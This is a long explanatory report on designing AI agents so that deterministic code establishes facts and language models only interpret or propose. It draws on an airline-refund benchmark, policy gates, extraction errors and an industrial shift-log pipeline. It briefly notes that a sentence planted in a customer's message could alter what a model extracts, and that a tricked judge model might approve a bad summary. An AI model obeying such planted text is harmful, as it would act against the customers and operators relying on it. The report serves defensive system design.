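# Dividing AI agents into code that establishes facts and models that judge

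## What the division between code and model is

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, one fragment at a time. It usually draws each fragment from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different answers on different runs. Ordinary code, such as a function that subtracts two dates, is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Anyone who builds an agent has to decide how much of the work to give to the model and how much to the code around it.

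In one widespread design, non-learned programs establish the facts by reading the data, doing the calculations and checking the rules. The model only interprets what these programs return or proposes what to do next. The programs and the data the system treats as authoritative (the record) form the *fact layer*, and the model calls form the *judgment layer*.

### An airline agent and one cancellation

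*τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that puts agents into conversations with simulated customers, includes an airline service agent and the full policy governing what it may do. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human. Otherwise, it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons. Refunds go to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

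Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket 74 hours ago, bought the insurance, and now asks to cancel for a refund because a meeting has moved. The airline has not cancelled the flight, and she has not yet travelled. The policy does not allow the refund, because the insurance covers cancellations for illness or weather, not for a moved meeting.

To get there, the agent has to look up her booking, which requires a tool call because the model cannot open a database itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request containing the name of an operation and its arguments, the application's code runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The model then produces either another request, which repeats the loop, or a final answer.

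In the usual version of this loop, one model does nearly everything. It requests the reservation, compares the booking time and insurance with the policy text in its prompt, decides whether a cancellation is allowed, writes the cancellation request in the right format, reads the result and reports it to the customer. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) criticises making the model planner, compiler, runtime engine and arbiter of policy at once. In the *τ²-Bench* airline agent, for example, the system prompt tells the model to follow a policy, which warns that "the API does not check that cancellation rules are met". If the model treats insurance alone as sufficient grounds for cancelling, the code still cancels the flight.

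*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) counts 32 validation checks in the tools of the benchmark's online shop and 18 in the airline's. Both policies contain unclear clauses, but in the shop, modifying an order changes its status and the tools then reject further changes, so the agent cannot act on its own reading of the unclear part. Across runs with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, unclear clauses affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks. The airline's rules are also more complicated, and Cao concedes that two domains are not enough to separate the effect of this complexity from the effect of the checks.

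### Three arrangements, and who fixes the facts in each

Code can take over parts of an agent's loop in several ways, and people use the same terms for designs that differ on the point most important to this report.

With *code-supplied facts*, a program reads the reservation, calculates how long ago it was booked, and gives the model a short statement, such as "booked 74 hours ago, economy, insured, no flights taken." The model interprets this statement and writes to the customer. It may still misstate the facts in its reply, but the program's record doesn't change, so anyone can check the reply against it.

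With a *gated proposal*, the model requests the cancellation and a gate approves or rejects the request. A gate is a check written as code, and the system must obey its result. Code establishes the facts here too, but only if the gate reads the reservation itself. If it takes the cabin class or the booking date from arguments the model filled in, it is checking only what the model supplied, not the actual booking.

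With *model-extracted facts*, the model turns free text into a value, and code applies rules to that value. The airline can hardly avoid this design, because its agent must, under the policy, obtain the reason for cancelling, and that reason exists only in the customer's words. If a customer writes that her meeting has moved and that she has been ill all week, the model has to choose a category for her reason. If it chooses health, the code will correctly apply the insurance rule and approve the cancellation, even if the meeting is her real reason. The model establishes the facts and the code judges, which is the reverse of code-supplied facts, although the two designs look the same in a diagram that shows only a model and code joined by an arrow.

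Working systems chain these arrangements. *SPL* (2026), which presents a way to write workflows that mix model calls with deterministic steps, recommends a pattern called plan-and-explain. The model first translates a problem into a form that a deterministic engine can process, such as a sequence of operations or a formal mathematical statement. The engine executes it, and the model then explains the result in plain language. The explanation uses facts supplied by code, but the translation relies on facts that the model extracted. The engine's exactness does not make the translation accurate, so if the translation is wrong, the engine correctly solves a different problem.

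### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Since "deterministic" often passes for a compliment, it helps to see a deterministic rule go wrong. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains a written-out checklist for the same airline agent. Its insurance rule asks whether the cabin is economy or basic economy and whether the customer bought insurance. The requirement that the insurance cover the reason has dropped out. Write F for "part of the trip flown", B for "booked within 24 hours", A for "airline cancelled", C for "business class", I for "insured" and R for "reason covered". Then a booking is cancellable under each version when:

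```
policy:     not F and (B or A or C or (I and R))
checklist:  not F and (B or A or C or (I and not C))
```

Business class is enough on its own, so the last bracket of the checklist reduces to I. Any insured passenger who has not yet flown may therefore cancel for any reason, so the customer whose meeting moved gets her refund.

In the paper, a model works through this checklist. A program that followed it exactly would make the same mistake on every such booking and record a pass each time, whereas a model with the original policy in its prompt might make the mistake only occasionally. Once somebody notices the mistake, however, correcting one line of the program fixes all future cases, and rerunning it on old bookings finds every past one. Determinism therefore makes errors uniform and easy to trace, but correctness depends on whoever wrote the rule.

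Sometimes there is no agreed correct rule to write. Cao points out that the policy's phrase "within the last 24 hrs" doesn't specify whether exactly 24 hours counts or from what moment the 24 hours are measured. A programmer must pick a reading, and the code will apply it consistently, but the reading has no more authority than the programmer who picked it.

The benchmark's own grading has had this trouble. After each conversation, a program compares the state of the database with an answer key, so the grading is deterministic. Yet according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for the first version of the benchmark, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in grading or specification. Some keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed on every attempt. The best accuracy is 58.8% on the full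 set and 83.1% on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty tasks, though some of those tasks may simply have been harder. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the 2026 revision, corrected many expected actions, but Cao found that it left the airline policy unchanged and set opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the same unclear point, whether a basic-economy passenger may upgrade the cabin and then change the flight.

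### Where the pattern comes from

The idea of surrounding an unreliable component with reliable checks is much older than language models. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, August 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an early and explicit statement of it for agents. An expert writes the procedure as source code, and an engine executes it step by step. The program calls the model at set points for bounded jobs such as interpreting an error log. Qiu, Ye and colleagues object to the usual loop because an instruction like "check eligibility for a refund" can be read in several ways, and the model picks a reading afresh on each run.

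They tested the design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under many constraints. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 35.6% of their plans met every constraint, against 18.0% for ATLAS, a Google system in which several model-driven agents share the work. The gain was in the commonsense rules, such as ending the trip where it began, which they had coded as checks. 54.4% of their plans met all of these rules, against 31.0% for ATLAS. They did slightly worse on the customer's explicit requirements, such as the budget, for which their program had fewer validators, scoring 38.9% against 42.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall gain was smaller, at 40.0% against 35.0%.

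Other figures in the paper deserve less trust. Its count of 11 commonsense violations in 1,000 tasks contradicts a table in which nearly half the plans break at least one commonsense rule. Qiu and colleagues also gave the competing systems the same rules as text in their prompts, and their own system still scored higher, with 37.2 against 24.5 for ATLAS. That is the right experiment for separating the effect of enforcing the rules from the effect of knowing them. But the score as they define it would be about 71 for their own system on the main results, so it is unclear what the 37.2 and 24.5 measure. For open-ended or fast-changing problems, they think an ordinary agent remains the better choice.

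Controlling the order of steps is also different from controlling facts. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for having code control the order, using the example of a model that has to fetch a list of web pages and fetches one twice, misses another or stops early. A plain loop in code cannot make these mistakes, and a stronger model will only make them less often. But a program can run its steps in the right order and still branch on something a model made up. Qiu and colleagues list classifying a user's intent among the jobs suited to the model, and wherever the code branches on that classification, the model has in effect chosen the path.

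*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, December 2025) gives a more formal version, which splits the state of a system in two. The workflow state holds only which checks have passed, and the environment state holds everything the model has generated and the error messages. After each piece of output, a guard function (a gate, in this report's terms) returns a pass or fail with an explanation. If the output passes, the workflow advances. Otherwise the workflow stays where it was, the system adds the explanation to the model's context, and the model tries again. If each attempt passes with probability at least ε, the chance of failing *n* times in a row is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. With this "dual-state" design, StarCoder2, a model with 15 billion parameters, went from solving a password-checking task in 0% of trials to solving it in 66%. Thompson tested only small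 models, with at most 15 billion parameters.

By spring 2026 practitioners were calling the same split a "deterministic shell" around a "probabilistic core", though such terms have spread faster than the supporting evidence. The business-software company Salesforce had by then moved its Agentforce product from purely model-driven reasoning to a hybrid, after agents lost track of which mandatory steps a customer had already completed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), a survey with no experiments of its own, proposed a "deterministic control plane" and a "probabilistic execution plane".

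### Leaks

Thompson's formula bounds the chance that no output passes the guard, but not the chance that an output that passes is wrong. A second experiment in the same paper shows how much this matters. The model first wrote tests and then had to write a program that passed them. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which had solved the earlier password task in every guarded trial, solved a password task in none of 50 trials. The two tasks were not identical, so the size of the drop is only indicative. But the failed runs showed that the model's tests were the cause. They often contained wrong expectations, for instance about the order of error messages, and the guard enforced them.

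A *leak* is a point at which a model's output settles what the system then treats as fact. The code after a leak is still deterministic, but its results are only as good as the model's output. *Deterministic beneath Stochastic*, an essay in a practitioner's newsletter, concludes that once code relies on model-derived data, "you have to treat the whole system as probabilistic". That is right about every result that depends on the leaked value, but it goes a little far in including the whole system. For example, a leak in the reason for cancelling doesn't affect the arithmetic on the booking date.

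Some leaks are avoidable. The faulty checklist uses the customer's stated reason to determine whether the airline cancelled the flight, although the airline can check its own schedule. The customer's private reason is harder to establish. A drop-down menu would remove the need for a model, but the system would then treat whatever the customer selects as fact.

Anyone who builds or evaluates an agent needs to know which questions code can settle, and whether a model helped produce the record that the code reads or the queries that fetch facts from it. They also need to know what the model outputs when a tool returns nothing usable, whether the gate enforces the policy or a mistranslation of it, and whether a sentence planted in a customer's message can change what the model extracts or proposes. Finally, they need to know whether the system's tests would catch any of these problems, since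 an answer key can be wrong in the same way on every run.

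## Deciding which questions code can settle

Dividing the work in a system like the airline's starts with separating the questions a program can answer from those it can't. This takes some care, because many rules that sound mechanical require judgment.

### A sorting procedure

The first step is to list everything the system relies on or tells people: the fields it reads (such as the booking time), the claims it makes to customers (such as when a refund will arrive) and the requirements it has to meet. Any rule with several conditions needs to be split. For example, a customer may cancel if she bought insurance and it covers her reason, but only the first condition can be checked in the database.

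The next step is to ask whether each item has one correct value that code can read, compute or test. Code can read the cabin class, compute the hours since booking, and test whether a credit card is in the customer's profile. Items like these belong in the fact layer. A model or a person has to judge the rest.

Some items fail because their wording doesn't fix a single value. Cao checks for this by asking whether each clause covers the situation, whether it settles borderline cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it depends on an unstated assumption. The airline's exception for a "business flight" fails because it doesn't settle whether a customer who bought economy and later upgraded has one. Cao found all 15 unclear points in the airline policy by reading its text, before looking at what any agent had done, so a builder can do this audit before writing any code.

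Other items have a correct value, but code has no trustworthy place to read it. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives an example from the rules of a working credit agent, which must not set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent itself writes that field, so reading it shows only what the agent recorded about its own conduct. If the customer consents by pressing a button and the website records the press, code can check that independent record.

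A check also needs more possible results than pass and fail. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow the rules of software projects, records a rule as "inapplicable" if the agent never did anything the rule covers. Otherwise an agent that did nothing would seem to have followed every rule. Missing data needs a separate result too, and Rhodes sends a case to a judge whenever the record lacks a field the check needs.

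### Most benchmarks have no rules to sort

The procedure needs written rules, and researchers who test agents often don't supply any. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety policy. Another 19 gave it only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. So 85% of the benchmarks stated no verifiable requirement. Seven stated one, and the papers on the other five gave too little information to tell.

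Some benchmarks expect agents to follow rules that their instructions don't state. One expects agents to refuse to forge a passport, a rule everyone would probably agree on. But unstated rules can also be inconsistent. Hong and colleagues also found a benchmark for sales agents in which one task treats a question about whether a lead "should be considered qualified" as a breach of privacy, while another expects an answer to nearly the same question. They had hoped to write explicit policies for benchmarks that lacked them, but gave up partly because no consistent rule could fit such pairs of tasks.

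Five of the seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements have rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concern agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. It is much easier to list in advance what an agent must not do when the agent has only a few tools. But benchmarks mostly reflect what researchers pay attention to, so they are an imperfect guide to commercial practice. An airline or a bank may well have more precise rules than the benchmark that imitates it.

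### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues then took three policies apart and asked which requirements code could enforce. They considered six kinds of check, which they illustrate with an airline agent:

- *API validation* compares a requested operation with the record before running it. (An API is the set of operations that a program offers to other programs.) Before cancelling a ticket, for example, code verifies that the ticket belongs to the customer.
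- A *schema constraint* restricts the form of the model's output. Code rejects anything that is neither a well-formed request to an airline tool nor a message to the customer.
- *Temporal logic* restricts the order of events, for example by blocking all other tools until the customer has logged in.
- *Information-flow control* tracks where data goes, and can keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent.
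- *User confirmation* means that code asks the customer to approve a cancellation, so that nothing depends on the model remembering to ask.
- A *response template* is a fixed text, such as a standard cancellation summary, that the customer sees in place of one the model writes.

API validation can still let through requests it should block if it relies on an argument that the model fills in. Hong and colleagues' cancellation tool gets the customer's ID this way. A model that has already looked up the ticket could copy the owner's ID from it, and the check would pass no matter who was asking. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

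### How much of a policy code can enforce

The three policies were for the *τ²-Bench* airline agent, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant that works with electronic medical records. Many of their sentences only describe things, such as what a customer profile contains. Hong and colleagues left these out and judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant, and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, or 74% overall.

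Most of the checks are also easy to build. API validation, schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates are enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements, and API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable airline requirements. Only five requirements, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build. When Hong and colleagues installed their checks in working agents, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

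The 74% may not hold for other policies. The airline and car policies come from the few benchmarks that state verifiable rules, so they are more precise than most. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so models wrote one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a prompt that asked for verifiable rules, and an automated hazard analysis using GPT-5 added another 38. A hospital might write quite different requirements. Leaving the medical policy out raises the share to 59 of 69, or 86%, so the overall figure depends a good deal on a policy that no hospital has used.

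A requirement also counts as "enforceable" if a check for it seems feasible, even if nobody has built one. Of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, Hong and colleagues built checks for 23, and the benchmark already enforced one. Checks for the other ten required medical knowledge they lacked, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs. They call their overall figure a lower bound because they may not have considered every kind of check. That is reasonable for what code could enforce in principle, but a builder without a medical expert would be able to enforce fewer requirements.

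### What resists code

The requirements that Hong and colleagues could not enforce fall into four groups. The first concerns tone, such as a medical assistant having to stay neutral. The second forbids "hallucination", meaning statements the model has made up. The third requires the agent to follow a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The fourth depends on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as asking.

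The ban on hallucination matters most here, because it covers the truthful reporting of facts. Code can establish that a customer booked 74 hours ago, and the model can still tell her that she booked yesterday. Comparing the dates and amounts in a reply with the record will catch some of these errors. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, relies on such word-level checks. It suggests adding a model judge to catch fabrications in different words and summaries that the evidence doesn't support, but doesn't provide one. It also recommends investigating when the judge disagrees with a rejection by code, rather than letting the judge overrule the code automatically.

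If an agent cites a document, code can test whether the document exists and whether the quoted words appear in it, but a model has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Suppose the airline agent tells the customer whose meeting moved that her insurance entitles her to a refund, and quotes the policy as saying that insurance "enables full refund if the user needs to cancel the flight". Those words are in the policy, so the quotation passes the test. But the sentence continues "given health or weather reasons", and a moved meeting is neither, so the claim is false.

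A model can still help with questions that code can't settle, especially if code has narrowed them. *Sapien* (2026), a system that enforces policies on agents, gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Code makes sure that the agent reads only that file and sends only one email, to Alice's address. A model then compares the email with the file and answers only yes or no to whether the summary is faithful. The model can block an email that code would have allowed, but it can't override code's decision to block one. If somebody tricks the model into saying yes, Alice may get a bad summary, but the agent still can't email anyone else.

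### Replacing a vague rule with a testable one

A builder can sometimes avoid the judgment by changing the rule. For the compensation rule, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this, but the new rule only stops the agent from paying compensation. The agent can still mention compensation in conversation, which the original rule was meant to prevent. The new rule also turns away a customer who writes "I want something back for this delay", although she has plainly asked.

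The new rule can also be stricter than the old one. A builder who wants the agent to collect the customer's details before her trip details can split the booking between two agents and start the second only when the first has finished. This guarantees the order but requires redesigning the system, and a customer who begins with "I need to be in Denver on Friday" may have to repeat herself.

Benchmark builders make this trade too. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which tests agents on office work, experts rewrote subjective criteria as properties that code could check in the finished file. "The report looks professional" might become "the report has a title page and uses one font", but an ugly report can meet both conditions. Rewriting a rule this way changes the policy, so a programmer should get approval from the people responsible for it.

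### Eight airline rules, sorted

The table applies the procedure to eight rules from the *τ²-Bench* airline policy.

| Rule | What code can settle | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The payment method must already be in the customer's profile | Whether it is there | Nothing |
| The agent may not cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown | Whether a flight has departed | The airline must define "the flight" |
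| A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking | The time since booking | The airline must say when the 24 hours start and whether exactly 24 counts |
| An insured customer may cancel for a covered reason | Whether she has insurance, and which categories of reason it covers | Which category her reason belongs to |
| The customer must explicitly confirm any change | Whether she pressed a button below the details | Whether a typed reply amounts to "yes" |
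| Compensation for a delay is $50 per passenger | Whether there was a delay, and the amount | Whether she has complained and wants to change or cancel |
| The agent may offer compensation only if the customer asks | Whether she is eligible | Whether she has asked |
| The agent may give only information that came from the customer or the tools | Whether dates and amounts in the reply match the record | Whether the rest of the reply follows from it |

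Only the payment rule is ready to code as it stands. The rules on flown trips and on the 24 hours will be ready once the airline settles what they mean. Cao notes that "the flight" could be the whole reservation or only the part that the customer wants to change, and Mistral-Large-3 used both meanings in different runs. Code can settle only part of each of the other five rules, and the rest usually depends on something the customer said. Even the confirmation rule needs a judgment if the customer types her answer, because people agree in many ways. A button avoids this but makes the conversation stiffer.

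The delay rule is also ambiguous. It allows compensation "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", which may or may not mean that the customer has to change or cancel first. In one of Cao's runs, GPT-5 read this as a requirement, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150. The amount matched the answer key, but the run scored zero because the key left the flights unchanged. A program for this rule could likewise calculate the right amount but pay it to the wrong people.

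The list of rules is worth keeping after they are sorted, including the rules that nobody has coded. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into gates, reports that a model judge objected to 14 database changes that had passed a code checker, because they fell under clauses the checker didn't cover. One of these clauses, on changing the origin or destination, would be easy to check in code, but another, on cancelling for a reason the insurance doesn't cover, would be much harder. A clean result from the checker therefore meant only that the agent had obeyed the coded clauses. The judge couldn't be treated as ground truth either, since in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the checker it was wrong about structural clauses, the kind that suit code.

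### Why a model should not do the sorting alone

*Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a tool for finding failures in records of agents' runs, also favours separating rules that a machine can check from those that require understanding meaning, and sending each to the right kind of check. A long policy makes it tempting to let a model separate the rules.

Rhodes tested this by asking GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus whether a condition could be settled by a fixed procedure or needed judgment. A typical rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding which conflicts are "material" takes judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on easy cases. On regulatory text, including the EU's AI Act, their agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement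 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The four models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Of 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules, all four assigned the same 41 to code, but 7 of these needed judgment. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgment, GPT-4o assigned 71% to code. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 20 of the 24 were marked as needing both code and judgment, and Rhodes counted these as judgment. Still, assigning a condition that needs judgment to code is the more dangerous error. Sending a date comparison to a model wastes a little money, but if code decides what is "material", the system approves disclosures whose substance nobody has assessed.

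Given more detailed instructions, with a decision procedure and worked examples, the models agreed on 71 conditions from the regulatory text that they had previously disputed, but their shared answer was right only 58% of the time. Different but equally correct examples raised this to 76%, though for a somewhat different set of conditions. All of these models are well behind the best of December 2026, which may do better. A small 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step did worse on the credit agent's rules than any of the four.

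Rhodes proposes having a model draft each check and then testing the check. The check must read fields that the agent can't write, and its result must change when the relevant facts change but not when only the wording of the record changes. On the credit agent's rules, this procedure accepted 20 conditions as suitable for code, 3 of them wrongly, so it was right 85% of the time. Simple agreement among the four models was right 83% of the time and covered twice as many conditions. For a policy with 51 requirements, like the airline's, it seems better for a person to sort them once and write down the reasons. That is much harder for the firms Rhodes has in mind, which face thousands of rules written by regulators.

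### A ladder of checks

Whatever the sorting leaves over still needs some kind of check. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks the options on a ladder with five levels:

1. A deterministic test with an exact answer, such as comparing a program's output with the known correct output.
2. A rule or constraint on the text, such as a required format.
3. A result from the real world that arrives later, such as a customer's response.
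4. A model judge that scores the work against written criteria.
5. A person who approves it.

For the airline, confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer is level 1, and finding out whether her refund arrived within seven business days is level 3. Using a model to decide whether she asked for compensation is level 4. Macedo's main advice is "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1", a mistake that is easy to make when the rest of the system receives a model's output as a plain "true" or "false". He also recommends that the judge be a different model from the one that did the work.

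Macedo sorted 50 published "loops", which are reusable instructions that keep a coding agent working until some check passes. In 35 of them, the main check was at level 1 or 2, and 11 relied mainly on a model judge. He did the sorting alone and took all the loops from a single catalogue. He also ran none of them, so these numbers describe what people design and not how well it works. Coding also suits the lower levels unusually well, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

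## Building the record from source data

Even an exact test is only as reliable as the record it checks against, and someone often has to build that record first from logs, forms or letters. Code can copy the parts that are already structured, but a model usually has to sort the entries and must read any value that exists only in prose.

### Microsoft's shift logs

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (June 2026) describes a prototype that turns an industrial shift log into a summary for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The engineers first gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but each had at least one required section missing or empty, in no pattern the engineers could explain.

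They then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and found that the log already contained the values for more than half of them. The time of an event, its identifier, the operator's description and the severity the operator assigned each have one correct value, which code can copy. Other fields, such as the type of event an entry describes or whether a problem was still active, need interpretation. The engineers recorded this division in a registry, a file that marks each field as either deterministic or requiring a model. Marking a field as deterministic bars the model from supplying it.

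The registry led to a pipeline with four passes:

1. Code copies the deterministic fields, puts the entries in order of time and keeps the original records.
2. The model decides which section each entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation. It attaches each answer to the entry's identifier.
3. Code merges the two. It builds each entry from the log and adds only the fields that the registry leaves to the model. If the model has also returned a severity that differs from the log, the code keeps the log's value and records the discrepancy.
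4. The model links the conclusions in the finished summary to entries in the log and rates its confidence in each link. Microsoft calls this pass the newest and least validated.

The merge never takes a copied field from the model, so the model's output can't change a severity or a time. In Microsoft's tests, every copied field matched the log. The classifications are still leaks, since a dashboard will show them as fact, but the registry lists where they are.

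### Sections that were silently empty

With this pipeline, 47% of the summaries were complete, or 7 of the 15 test logs. The engineers compared the failures with the logs they came from and found that, in every failing case, the operator had logged no system conditions. This left sections empty in three ways:

- The model correctly put nothing in a section because no entries belonged there. The merge code should have noted that there was nothing to report, but it did so only after finding source records to check, and there were none.
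- The operator had logged nothing at all, and the code couldn't tell a quiet shift from a bug.
- The model returned no follow-up tasks, and the code passed on an empty list.

The engineers fixed this by making the system record when it finds nothing. If a log contains no conditions, the system now adds an entry, timed at the start of the shift, listing what the system examined and didn't find. If there are no follow-up tasks, it records the number of conditions and the length of the handover note it reviewed. These changes raised the share of complete summaries to 73% and then to 100%, and it stayed at 100% when the engineers switched to another model.

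This is a sensible fix, because a crew needs to know whether a blank means a quiet shift or broken software. But the entry about follow-up tasks can present the model's mistake as a fact the code has checked. Some of those tasks come from the operator's handover note, which is prose, so only the model reads it. If the model overlooks a request to check a valve, the code will report that it reviewed the note and identified nothing. The next crew will probably take this to mean that nothing is outstanding, although the code has established only the note's length.

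The rise from 0% to 100% is also limited evidence of accuracy, because Microsoft checked only whether every required section existed and had content. A complete but false summary would pass. The rise from 47% to 100% came entirely from filling blanks with statements of absence. The engineers never checked whether the values in the first prototype's summaries were right, so nobody knows whether its facts were less accurate. All 15 logs were synthetic, and the engineers had not asked experts in the work to check how they sorted the fields.

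### An entry the model leaves out

Microsoft describes failures in the new system as "explicit, never silent". The merge code it published allows an exception. In outline, the code works like this:

```
for each section of the summary:
    for each identifier the model listed under that section:
        copy the time, description and severity from the log
        add the model's classification
```

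A wrong severity from the model does no harm because the code uses the severity in the log. If the model invents an identifier, the program stops with an error because the log has no such entry. If it lists an identifier under two sections, the entry appears twice, and a reader may notice. But if it leaves an identifier out of every list, the loop never reaches that entry and the program raises no error.

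In an invented example, a shift log has ten entries, numbered 1 to 10. In entry 7, the operator reports that the gas detector in the pump room failed its self-test, and marks this as high severity. The model lists entries 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 under events, and 3, 6, 9 and 10 under ongoing conditions. It omits entry 7, so the merge produces nine entries. Their identifiers, times, descriptions and severities make 36 copied values, all of which match the log. Both sections have content, so the summary counts as complete. The failed detector is still in the original records that the first pass kept, but it is missing from the sections that the next crew reads.

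Comparing two sets of identifiers exposes the loss:

```
log    = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10}
routed = {1, 2, 4, 5, 8} | {3, 6, 9, 10}

log - routed     # {7}: lost
routed - log     # empty: nothing invented
```

Code can then put entry 7 in a section for unsorted entries, where the crew will see it. Alternatively, code can loop over the log and look up the section the model chose for each entry, and the lookup for entry 7 would come back empty. Either way, the model needs an explicit option to leave an entry out, or the check will flag every routine entry that the summary rightly skips.

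The comparison can't detect an entry in the wrong section. If the model files the failed detector under routine maintenance, the two sets still match. A copied severity field helps, because code can use it to show every high-severity entry at the top of the summary, wherever the model filed it.

A second model is a poor check for whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested model judges on notes of medical consultations. They paired each correct note with a copy that contained one error, and measured how often the judge scored the faulty copy lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs of judge, all using one GPT-family model without extended reasoning, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests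 this is because a reviewer can challenge an item that is present, but has to work out the full list herself to notice a missing one.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. Their best version caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the correct ones. The identifiers in a shift log already form such a list, so code can do the same comparison exactly and with almost no compute.

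This matters more as the source gets longer. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than fifty, mostly because it dropped whole records. If a long document has no identifiers, code can still check for missing records by counting the rows or comparing the sum of the extracted amounts with a printed total.

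Asking for many decisions in one prompt can also produce failures that are easier to catch. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) had models classify political texts. When the models handled one text at a time, 0.064% of the answers were unusable, meaning they had the wrong format or a label that wasn't on the list. With ten texts in a prompt, GPT-5.5 gave unusable answers for 68% of the texts in one task. Code can reject these answers and resend the texts one at a time.

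### When the source is free text

In the shift log, code copies the contents of each entry and the model sorts the entries. With a letter or a phone call, the model has to extract the value itself. Tiaton's essay *The architecture question hiding behind every AI deployment* argues for letting models extract and rules decide, and gives an example from fraud screening. The model extracts an amount of $47,000, the country Nigeria and an account age of 3 days. Rule 12 then sends the payment to the fraud team because it is above $10,000 and the account is less than 7 days old. The essay calls the explanation for this decision "a fact", because anyone can trace it to a particular rule, its version and the person who last changed it.

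If the customer had written $4,700 and the model recorded $47,000, Rule 12 would fire correctly on the wrong amount, and the audit trail would show no error. If the model instead read "3 days" as "3 months", a suspicious payment would go through, and the audit trail would again show no error. Tiaton's *The role confusion at the heart of most AI agent architectures* recommends checking the model's output against a contract that fixes the type and permitted values of each field. This would keep "a lot of money" out of the amount field, but it would not catch the extra zero, because $4,700 and $47,000 are both valid amounts.

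*PAGR* (2026) proposes systems that retrieve facts and keep a proof of where each came from. It distinguishes what a passage states, which anyone can check by rereading it, from a model's interpretation of the passage. An extracted value is evidence only of the model's interpretation, so these systems treat it as a hypothesis and add it to the record only after it passes an independent check.

The bank in this example has the payment amount and the date it opened the account in its own systems. Code can take both inputs to Rule 12 from there, so the bank doesn't need the model's reading.

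### How often models misread

The error rate depends heavily on the documents. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, measured it on four datasets with models from 2025. On texts containing personal details, GPT-5 filled in 97.9% of the fields correctly, but got every field right in only 46% of the texts. There were 56 kinds of detail to look for, so even a low error rate per field left more than half the texts with at least one error. If errors were independent, about 30% of the texts (0.979⁵⁶) would have been flawless. The actual share was higher because errors tended to fall in the same texts.

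On insurance claims, GPT-5 got 76.7% of the fields right and Gemini 3 Pro got 77.5%, and each handled only 30% of the claims without a mistake. Goh and Mueller, who wrote the claims, work for Cleanlab, which offers a tool for detecting such errors. Each claim has four main fields, each containing several details, so one wrong detail may make a quarter of the claim count as wrong.

Newer models can do much better on orderly documents. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models read Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels. The models filled in 76 fields, and a program used some of them to choose the frequencies at which to shake the panels less. In November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 98% to 100% of the 224 facts in these records, depending on how the text was presented, and stated none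 wrongly. Qwen-plus made a few errors, all of them plausible.

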